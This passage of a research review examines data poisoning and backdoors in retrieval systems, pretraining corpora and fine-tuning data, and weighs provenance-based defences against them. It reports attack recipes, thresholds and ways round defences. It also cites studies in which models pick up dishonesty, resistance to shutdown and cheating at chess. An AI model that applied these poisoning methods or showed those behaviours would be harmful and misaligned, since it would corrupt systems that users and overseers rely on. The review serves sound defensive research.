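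The insiders' documents were also fairly weak, succeeding about one time in ten without any defence. Patil only simulated the signatures, so the test could not reveal the kinds of faults that Golaszewski and colleagues found in real C2PA validators. The later version lists working digital signatures among its components.

Insiders succeeded more often, 17.5% of the time, when they edited an existing document in place. A false dose in a new document contradicts the protocol already in the index, and a content check can detect the contradiction. If the insider changes the protocol itself, the true dose may no longer be there for comparison. An append-only log would at least preserve the old version. The hospital could also require a second employee to sign every change to a dose. An insider would then need an accomplice, a stolen key or a colleague who signs without checking.

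The checks need little time or storage. In the original version they took about 6 milliseconds and 384 bytes per document, so a hospital could process 100,000 documents in ten minutes and store the records in under 40 megabytes. The later version, which does different work, takes about 7 milliseconds per document and 8 per query. Patil compares this with roughly 500 milliseconds for a language model to write an answer.

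### Does success fall with the unsigned share?

The original version of *RAGShield* contains a theorem that attack success falls in proportion to the share of the index without signatures. If *c* is the signed share and *s*₀ is the success rate with no defence, success would fall to

(1 − *c*) × *s*₀.

An attack that succeeded 97% of the time would then succeed about 0.1% of the time in an index where 99.9% of passages had signatures.

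Signing most of a database does little to stop the attacks described above if the system still admits unsigned passages and ranks all passages by similarity alone. Suppose that 99.9% of the roughly 2.7 million passages in the Natural Questions database are signed, which leaves about 2,700 unsigned, and an attacker adds five more unsigned passages. The retriever still picks those five because they are the most similar to the target question, and signing other passages does not change anyone's similarity score. The attack's success rate stays near 97%.

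If the system instead rejects every unsigned passage, outsiders can add nothing. Their success rate is then zero, even when the organisation has signed only a tenth of its documents and has to leave out the rest. In both cases, the rule for admitting passages determines whether outsiders succeed, and their success rate does not fall gradually as the organisation signs more of its documents.

The theorem is more accurate for a system that admits unsigned passages but ranks them low. The attack then fails if signed passages fill the context for the target question. If this happens for a share *q* of questions, and the attacker picks a question at random, the success rate is about (1 − *q*) × *s*₀. This formula has the same form as Patil's result but counts questions instead of passages. The two shares can differ greatly, since a hospital may have a thousand signed passages about common drugs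 and none about a rare one. An attacker who knows this will target the rare drug, so even the corrected formula underestimates the success rate.

### Checking numbers against other sources

In the later version, Patil includes a short proof that signatures alone cannot stop insiders. Many defences that inspect content fail too, because they look for unusual embeddings, and an embedding mostly captures the subject of a passage. When Patil changed a US tax deduction in a passage from $22,500 to $72,500, the cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.9998. Changing the hospital's dose from 5 to 50 milligrams would probably have just as little effect.

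The later system therefore extracts each number along with what it refers to, and compares it with the same figure in other sources. If three sources give a deduction of $15,000 and a new document gives $15,500, the system blocks the new passage and replaces it with one that has the agreed figure. It also keeps a calendar of official updates, so a tax figure that changes in the wrong month raises an alert.

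The system detected all 430 altered passages that Patil made from five tax publications, while a check based on embeddings missed 81.6% of them. But Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two passages, which was true of 86 of the 199 distinct figures in the collection. The result therefore provides little evidence about figures that appear only once. When an attacker knew how the system worked, 43 of 139 attempts got past it, for example by writing "$15.5K" or spelling the number out. The system raised no false alarms on 100 ordinary passages, but those were Wikipedia texts with no government figures to check. A better test would have used genuine corrections and unusual but true amounts.

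Patil suggests using the same approach for drug doses. The hospital would need several independent sources for each dose, and a provenance record can help it check whether they are independent. If a leaflet and a website both copied the protocol, an error in the protocol would appear in all three, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### Voting among passages

Other defences compare the retrieved passages with each other when a user asks a question. RobustRAG (Xiang et al., 2024) has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers by voting on their keywords or on the next word. The vote treats all sources alike, so if one planted passage lists 50 milligrams and four accurate ones list 5, the planted passage is outvoted. Voting discards a lot of information and works badly for long answers such as biographies.

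*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but replaces the keyword vote. A second model tests every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest group of passages whose answers do not contradict each other and passes only those passages to the language model. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. For example, if the passages ranked 1 and 2 give 5 milligrams and those ranked 3 and 4 give 50, the system keeps 1 and 2. If a fifth passage also gives 50 milligrams, the system keeps 3, 4 and 5 despite their lower ranks.

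Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen group very likely contains no planted passage if the system retrieves enough passages, the attacker controls at most a fifth of them, and the model that looks for contradictions makes few mistakes. If the system retrieves ten passages, the limit is two planted passages. PoisonedRAG's five passages would exceed the limit unless the system retrieved at least 25.

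For larger sets of results, their system uses reliability more directly, to weight which passages it samples. It draws 20 samples of two passages each, answers the question from each sample, and looks for a consistent majority among the answers. In their experiments with 50 results, each passage had nine tenths of the weight of the one ranked above it. The system still performed reasonably well when an attacker controlled the lowest-ranked 40% of the passages, but those passages had under 4% of the total weight. If an attacker controlled only the top five, those passages would have 41% of the weight, and at least one of them would appear in about two thirds of the samples.

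Jiao and colleagues compared the two defences with their own, GuardRAG, which assumes that passages planted together are unusually similar to each other. It groups the retrieved passages by similarity, then removes the most suspicious group of three or more, judged by size, closeness and relevance to the question. The table gives the range of attack success across three sets of questions, with PoisonedRAG passages among ten candidates.

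| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22–32% | 23–40% | 68–74% | 77–87% |
| RobustRAG | 24–30% | 30–37% | 20–33% | 62–76% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 14–20% | 37–46% | 12–18% | 30–48% |
| GuardRAG | 0–12% | 0–8% | 3–12% | 2–8% |

Both counts of planted passages exceed the one-fifth limit, so these results do not contradict the proof by Shen and colleagues. But with five planted passages, GPT-4o did somewhat worse with ReliabilityRAG than with no defence. A likely reason is that the planted passages often formed the largest consistent group, so the filter removed the honest ones that GPT-4o could otherwise have used. The retriever in this test also ranked passages by similarity to the question, which favours the attacker, who usually writes the closest match.

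GuardRAG does best here, but it needs at least three planted passages to form a group, so it offers no protection of this kind against the single passage that Yang and colleagues used. An attacker who knew about GuardRAG and chose more varied passages still succeeded 23% of the time. The method can also remove correct passages. Adding paraphrases of correct passages, with no poison, reduced accuracy from 90% to 72%. A hospital whose protocol, leaflet and website all give the right dose in similar words could have the same problem.

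In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) try removing each passage in turn and discard the one whose removal most changes the answer or makes the model more certain. This stopped every attack in their completed tests on Natural Questions, but they wrote the poisoned passages themselves and have not yet tested the method on PoisonedRAG. It may work less well there, because removing one of five passages that support the same false answer leaves four that still support it.

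These methods need no signatures, but they require more computation for every question. RAGuard runs the model six times for five passages. Yang and colleagues found that 100 questions took 25 minutes with RobustRAG and 3.4 minutes without it, and their attack still succeeded against RobustRAG 69.2% of the time. The attack succeeded 48.0% of the time against TrustRAG, which groups passages and has the model assess them.

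### Estimating which sources are reliable

Votes become more useful if reliable sources count for more, but somebody has to decide which sources those are. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, propose a method called RA-RAG that estimates reliability from agreement. It puts a set of factual questions to each of *N* sources, using only that source's documents, and takes a vote on every question. Source *i* then gets a reliability *w*ᵢ, the share of its answers that match the winning ones, and a voting weight of

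*v*ᵢ = *N* × *w*ᵢ − 1.

The system repeats the vote with the new weights until the weights stop changing. With nine sources, one that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that is right 10% of the time gets −0.1. Two good sources could therefore outvote seven bad ones, if the accuracy estimates were correct.

In a simulation with nine sources of these two kinds, an equal vote became much less accurate once more than four were hostile, while RA-RAG's accuracy fell far less. The researchers also used news reports to estimate the reliability of two politicians and a social media account, and got 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from fact-checks.

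The method is more vulnerable if hostile sources coordinate. The estimation begins with an equal vote, so if five of the nine sources give the same false answers, those answers win the vote. The honest sources then get low weights, and repeating the vote makes the problem worse. An average over many questions can also hide a targeted attack. An attacker could publish hundreds of accurate health articles, earn a high weight, and then change one dose. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger from hacked accounts, and that specialised topics are hard to check when few sources cover them.

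Both RA-RAG and RAGShield depend on correctly identifying the source, so it makes sense to attach reliability scores to sources with verified signatures.

### What open web search changes

Since almost no web text has a credential, a chatbot that searches the web cannot rely only on signed pages. Shen and colleagues use the search engine's ranking as a substitute, and argue that getting a page to the top is hard because search companies have fought manipulation for more than two decades. Their argument is reasonable for popular questions, where an attacker has to compete with many established sites. But ranking does not guarantee protection. Hwang and colleagues cite a report that the search service Perplexity had repeated misinformation from AI-generated spam blogs.

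Votes are also easier to rig on the web. One person can register a hundred sites, and forty honest sites may have copied the same mistaken paragraph. Counting each site as an independent source would overstate the evidence in both cases. Provenance can help with copies if the record identifies the original, but attackers have no reason to disclose that they own several sites. A cautious system could give each source it has verified its own vote and give all the others one shared vote.

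Rare topics remain a problem because there may be no genuine pages to outvote the planted ones. When Osmanovic Thunström's team invented bixonimania, the only pages about it were presumably their own. Any vote among those pages would have been unanimous, and only checking who wrote them could have shown that they all came from one source.

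## Pretraining corpora: how much unrecorded data an attacker needs

The coverage premise holds if the unrecorded part of a corpus is too small for a successful attack. Whether 99% or 99.9% coverage is enough depends on how much poison an attack needs, and until recently researchers expected that amount to grow with the corpus. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and others planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of a model's training tokens. If every attack needed 0.1%, a developer with 99.9% coverage would be fairly safe, because the attacker would have to write nearly all of the unrecorded data. Large models would also be harder to poison than small ones, because they are usually trained on more data. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens.

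### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the corpus. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They usually used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which gave the largest models more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times.

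The backdoor made a model write gibberish. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 ordinary prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the output, which measures how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

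The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 for every model size and every amount of clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. For this backdoor, *n* in the opening section's sum is therefore probably between 100 and 250, and it stayed in that range while the corpus grew twentyfold. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

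Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour. They continued pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point with poisoned data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Packing many of them into one training batch made each less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive updates.

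They also repeated the test in fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They fitted a formula to the results, in which *k* is the number of poisoned examples and *N* is the size of the dataset:

success rate = 0.86 × *N*^(−0.86^*k*).

By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit almost as well, so the exact numbers are not reliable. The language-switching backdoor gave a similar result in GPT-3.5-turbo, where success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes they tried.

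### Whether the backdoor survives later training

A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish straight after pretraining may not last until release, because developers train the model further. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean data, the backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In their fine-tuning experiment, the attack's success rate fell close to zero when they put all the poison first and followed it with 100,000 clean examples.

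They also simulated safety training with up to 2,000 examples in which someone asks a question in German and the model answers in English. This nearly eliminated the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples reduced its success rate to below 30%. But these examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to counter.

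A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. This took three more training stages, all on clean data: imitating good examples, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would run the attacker's program.

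The backdoor survived all three stages. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. In single tries, the largest agent issued it 50.9% of the time. A rare string of characters worked less well as a trigger, with a rate of 10.5% for the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and the poisoning was not visible in their scores on standard benchmarks.

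These results make later training look like an unreliable defence, but they also suggest that 250 documents would not be enough for every backdoor. At the document length Hu and colleagues used, 0.1% of the corpus was about 500,000 documents. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the agent responded to the rare trigger on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave 0.8%, so neither number is precise. All three model sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as a corpus grows. Nobody seems to have repeated the 250-document test on a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

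### The coverage sum

If *n* is 250 for at least some attacks, the coverage premise becomes very demanding. Let *N* now be the number of documents in the corpus, *c* the share with a record that someone can check, and *f* the share of the unrecorded documents that come from the attacker. The number of unrecorded poisoned documents is

*u* = (1 − *c*) × *N* × *f*.

In the opening section's example, 99.9% coverage of a billion documents leaves a million unrecorded. If the developer admits them anyway, the attacker needs 250 of them, so *f* only has to be 0.025%. Coverage would have to exceed 99.999975% to leave fewer than 250 documents unrecorded. The problem gets worse as corpora grow. At 99.9% coverage, a corpus of ten billion documents has ten million unrecorded ones, and the attacker needs 0.0025% of them.

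High coverage would still hinder an attacker who planted text on random pages, since only one page in a thousand would be unrecorded. But anyone can check whether a page has a valid signature, so an attacker can target unsigned pages or create new ones. As in a retrieval index, the rule for handling unrecorded data matters more than the amount of it.

Partial coverage also lets a developer filter only the unrecorded documents, so fewer honest ones are lost. Suppose a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Running it on the whole corpus of a billion documents would discard about ten million honest ones, while running it on only the unrecorded million would discard about 10,000. To get 250 poisoned documents through, the attacker would have to submit 25,000. These would make up over 2% of the unrecorded documents, where a cluster of similar texts is much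 easier to notice than among a billion. But Hu and colleagues point out that an attack needs so little poison that a filter has to catch nearly all of it, and they recommend also checking an agent's commands before they run.

### Getting documents in through comments

An attacker also needs a way to get the documents into the corpus. Expired domains and well-timed edits to Wikipedia are two ways, but both depend on particular sources. Comment sections reach the web at large, and Graf and colleagues arrived at their 0.13% estimate for them with a method they call HalfLife, which multiplies three probabilities:

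P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters),

where each probability applies only to the pages that remain after the previous step.

For the first, they searched 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl for signs of comment software and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced the comments in their copies of the pages with invented questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. The extraction program kept 71.9% of these. The filters removed most of the rest. Rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of what remained, which comes to 5.5%. The product is

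0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. To get 250 documents into the corpus, an attacker would need about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts.

This number could be too low, because many comment sections require an account. In a separate count of pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% let people post without one. Using only those pages would raise the number to about 800,000. Moderators would also delete some comments, which the simulation could not measure. On the other hand, more than 180,000 of the 190,000 attempts are on pages with no comments, which an attacker would skip. Graf and colleagues consider anything between 100,000 and a million pages feasible for someone with automated tools.

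Their estimate combines a delivery route from one experiment with a threshold from another, and the two do not match well. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poison. Gibberish is also the easiest kind of poison for processing to remove. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite poisoned documents in the style of Wikipedia, as some developers do with web text, the gibberish survived in 1.2% of them. Plain false claims, such as that one company's products are better than another's, survived in 65.3%. A wrong dose in an ordinary sentence would probably survive more often than a gibberish backdoor, but nobody has shown that 250 such sentences would change a model's answers.

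Advertisements were the route that failed. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertisement slots in stored pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Even when the researchers ran the scripts on 10,000 pages, most advertisements appeared in separate frames that the extraction program could not read, and none of the text it could read came from advertisers.

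### How poisoned comments affect a model

To test whether comments can influence a model, Graf and colleagues trained models on short texts that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from a clean model of the same size. "Tuning" means clean instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

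| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
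| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the results mostly support the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison and the 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% both trained on a little under 300,000 tokens of poison. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, even though the larger model trained on 11 times as much text. The match is weaker for the 150-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models, whose preferences shifted by 16.0 and 11.2 points after training on 600,000 and 520,000 tokens of poison.

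Tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The largest model kept none of its shift when the poison lacked labels such as "Q:" and "A:", which make poison easier for a filter to spot.

In contrast, Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. The difference may come from the trigger. A preference for Boeing affects answers to ordinary questions, so ordinary chat training can change it, but a backdoor affects only prompts with the trigger, and the clean training data may contain few or none of those. If this explanation is right, the false dose from the hospital page is easier to remove by accident than a backdoor, though neither experiment tested medical facts.

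The amounts in these experiments are also much larger than 250 comments. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even the lowest rate, 0.001%, is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. If each comment has a 0.13% chance of inclusion, an attacker would need almost eight million attempts to get that many into the corpus.

### A reputable page with a stranger's text

Even if every page on the web had a valid signature from its publisher and a developer rejected anything unsigned, the stranger's comment could still enter the corpus, because it is on the hospital's page. Coverage would be 100% and *u* would be zero, but the comment would count towards *r*, the poisoned items that get in with a record. If 3.4% of pages have comments, a crawl of a billion signed pages contains about 34 million whose publishers may have signed other people's writing.

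Coverage measured in pages is therefore a poor guide to how much text has a known author. A developer needs to know which part of the page each passage came from, and current pipelines discard that information. Graf and colleagues point out that the filters score whole documents, treating an article and the comments under it as one text. A bad comment can pass the quality classifier if it appears under a good article.

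Graf and colleagues suggest having the extraction program handle comments separately. It could delete them or filter them more strictly, for example by quality or age. This looks practical, because their own simulation had to locate comments to replace them, and the same method could delete or label them. Of the pages with comments, 85% used WordPress, so a few rules would cover most of them. An attacker could look for sites with unusual comment software that the rules miss, but there would be far fewer of those.

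The extraction program could also record a separate source for the article and for each comment, the finer division recommended in the opening section. The hospital would not have to sign anything, because the developer can label passages from the structure of the page. The labels would be only as reliable as the developer's crawl and extraction program.

They also propose provenance-aware filtering, in which the developer flags or down-weights pages that let anyone post without an account. This is easier to add to an existing pipeline, but it penalises the hospital's article for the comment form underneath and misses comments from attackers who register. A third proposal is to compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat pages with new comments as riskier. That would help against a sudden campaign, but an attacker who posted slowly would look much like ordinary visitors,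 and busy discussions would trigger constant warnings. Graf and colleagues did not test any of these measures.

Deleting comments does not work for forums or question-and-answer sites, where visitors write everything. These sites contain a lot of useful text, including explanations that appear nowhere else. To keep it, the developer would need a record of each account's age and other posts. The developer could then spot a new account that repeats one claim on many sites, but might miss an old account that someone has bought or stolen.

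### When website owners supply the poison

Some website owners want to poison AI models, unlike the unwilling hosts discussed so far. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported the launch of a project that asks website owners to feed bad data to AI companies' crawlers. According to its website, its founders want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they consider a threat to humanity. One member told The Register that the people involved work for major US AI companies. The project's server generates faulty text or code for each request, which website owners can pass to crawlers while human visitors see the normal site.

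Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 of these pieces in August 2026 for *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They checked a sample of 322 by hand, and 68% contained broken logic, invented facts or misused programming functions. They then ran the full collection through copies of public filtering pipelines. Of the code, 93.6% passed the pipeline for StarCoder2, an open code model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. About two thirds of the code was faulty both before and after filtering.

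The results for text varied much more. The pipeline for the corpus C4 let through 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, the one for FineWeb 13.0%, and the one for DCLM-baseline 0.1%. These differences do not show that some pipelines are better at recognising errors. Most of the text resembles technical documentation, and most of it was removed by a rule requiring most words to contain a letter. That rule removed genuine documentation even more often, and FineWeb's pipeline let through only 0.3% of the genuine documentation. DCLM-baseline's pipeline removes nearly everything, letting through only 0.2% of unfiltered web pages. Its quality classifier, used alone, accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

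Filters that judge style cannot find well-written errors, so a document's source may be the best clue. Poison Fountain rarely sends the same text twice (98% of the 2,000 pieces were unique), so a list of known hashes would miss most of it. Zhang and colleagues instead found it in Common Crawl by looking up addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. A developer who records each document's address could remove these documents the same way. This is harder when other websites pass the text on, because the recorded address then belongs to an ordinary site. If that site signed everything it sent to crawlers, the poisoned pages would carry valid signatures that correctly identified the owner, who had chosen to serve them.

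Little of this material has reached public archives so far. In the first six monthly crawls of 2026, Zhang and colleagues found 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own server. They also found that Common Crawl had stored hundreds of pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. One such page was among the more than 443 million documents they searched in the released FineWeb corpus. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more, but those companies do not publish what they store. The 93.6% figure for code also depends on someone uploading the code to public repositories, because StarCoder2's developers took their data from there and not from web pages. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown.

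Fourteen documents, or even 250, are unlikely to do the kind of damage that Poison Fountain's founders want. They are trying to make models worse in general, and that appears to depend on the share of poison in the corpus. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models on clean and randomly corrupted text and compared their perplexity on clean text. If ε is the poisoned share, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately

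Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*,

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If *a* were 1, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would cut the damage to a tenth, and if *a* were 2, it would cut the damage to a hundredth.

High coverage limits this kind of attack. If 99.9% of the corpus has reliable records and comes from honest sources, ε cannot exceed 0.1%, even if the attacker wrote everything else. But that remaining 0.1% could still contain enough documents for 4,000 separate backdoors that need 250 documents each.

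### Behaviour that never appears in the data

In the experiments above, the poisoned text contains or describes the planted behaviour, so a filter could in principle look for it. But in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used a technique they call indirect poisoning to teach models to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither was in the training data.

Training on a text shifts a model's weights in a particular direction. Bouaziz and colleagues calculated the direction in which training on a secret prompt and response would shift the weights, then used an optimisation program to find other texts that shift them in nearly the same direction. A model trained on enough of these texts learns the secret pair without training on the pair itself.

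They tested this on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough. In one test on the 360-million-parameter model, the poison made up 0.003% of 5 billion tokens, or 150,000 tokens, which is fewer than in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Larger models learned the secret more readily. The researchers counted how often the tokens of the secret response were among the model's most likely predictions, which is easier to achieve than making the model write the whole response. For the largest model, the probability of getting such a result by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵.

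To use this method, an attacker must know how the target model splits text into tokens and must first train a similar model. The resulting texts are strings of barely connected words, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. The researchers also inserted many copies of each text, most of which deduplication would probably remove. For now, ordinary filters would catch these texts much more easily than they would catch Poison Fountain's code.

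If someone found a way to make the texts read naturally, searching a corpus for the planted behaviour would find nothing. A rule that admits only recorded sources would still work against outsiders, because it does not depend on recognising the poison. But Bouaziz and colleagues designed the method for dataset owners, who could plant a secret in their own data and later test whether a company had trained on it without permission. An owner who did this would publish the poison under their own name, with a valid signature and a matching hash.

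## Fine-tuning data: when the supplier is known and the data is still poisoned

A fine-tuning set is small enough for a developer to know where every example came from. A company that orders 20,000 medical questions and answers can record who wrote each one and reject any example without a signature. Coverage is then 100%, *u* in the opening section's sum is zero, and an attack can succeed only through *r*, the poisoned items with good records. The defence therefore depends on the trust premise, that recorded sources do not supply poison.

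An attacker needs few examples, somewhere between 50 and 90 in one test by Souly and colleagues. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat a phrase of the attacker's choice as negative across hundreds of tasks outside the training data. One contractor could write that many in a few days. In the same study, filtering the data gave only moderate protection and made the models less accurate.

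### Identified, accountable and safe suppliers

Most fine-tuning data comes from people paid to write it, published instruction sets, users' ratings of a chatbot's answers, or other models. A developer can learn different things about each source.

| Supplier | What a record can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Who submitted each answer, when, and who reviewed it | Whether that person wrote the answer or copied it from a chatbot |
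| Public instruction sets | The publisher, the version and a hash of the files | Who wrote the individual examples |
| User feedback | The account, the time and the conversation that the user rated | Whether one person runs many accounts |
| Other models | The exact model, its instructions and its settings | Whether the output passes on an unwanted trait |

A supplier is identified if the record names it correctly. It is accountable if somebody can trace a bad example back to it and impose a penalty, such as ending a contract. It is safe if its data does not make the model misbehave. Signatures help identify a supplier, and contracts and reviews help hold it accountable, but none of these establishes that it is safe.

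Suppose a contractor signs an answer that gives the hospital's drug a starting dose of 50 milligrams. The developer knows who wrote it and can stop paying them. That may deter some attackers, but not one who earns more from the attack than from the job, and it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. A provenance record looks the same whether bad data was added deliberately or by accident. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar distinction between deliberate contamination, by someone who does not control the rest of the dataset, and imperfect curation, in which bad data gets in without malice.

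A model cannot be accountable in this sense, though the company that runs it can be. But the company may not know how the model's output will affect another model.

### Data that looks harmless

A developer who cannot rely on the supplier can read the data, but some harmful datasets contain nothing that looks harmful. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset made the model more dishonest, so Anthropic changed the training of the next version. There was no attacker, and a complete record of the dataset's origin would not have predicted the problem.

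Ye and colleagues automatically produced 6,575 datasets with side effects of this kind. Each has about 150 examples that resemble ordinary fine-tuning data, and training on it makes one of eight unwanted behaviours more common, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who were shown 64 of the datasets identified the behaviour in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86% on the same datasets, so it is worth having a model read fine-tuning data.

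The collection includes weak effects as well as strong ones. A dataset qualified if the behaviour rose clearly above its usual rate and appeared in at least three test responses. The researchers developed the datasets on a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, although many of the datasets also worked on larger models and other model families.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass an automated safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

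### Subliminal learning

Data written by a model can have a better record than any contractor's work. The developer may own the model, know its weights to the last bit, and have a log of every instruction it received. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that such data can still pass on a trait that appears nowhere in the text, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. It has four steps:

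1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt, a standing instruction, which tells it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The student never receives the prompt about cats.
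4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student often names the teacher's animal. In one test by Nief and colleagues, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

The system prompt slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. Nief and colleagues suggest that the student learns to reproduce those numbers by encoding the teacher's preference for wolves, which then affects its other answers. A model with different weights presumably lacks this link between the numbers and wolves. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

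Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found the same limit with a skill. They trained a teacher to count letters in a text, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed anything about counting or spelling. A student with the same base model, trained on what remained, improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, about the same as before.

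In one test, a teacher model passed a backdoor to its students through number sequences. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, but the sequences it wrote contained no names or French. After training on about 90,000 of them, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and on none of the others. In another test, a teacher that cheated at computer chess passed on the habit through numbers alone. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

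An outside supplier would find this backdoor harder to plant than the researchers did in the experiment that gave the 23.5% rate. The students in that experiment trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which a supplier of plain text does not provide. When the researchers used only the text, they needed 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

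Subliminal learning is also sensitive to the training method. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. If *W*₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*,

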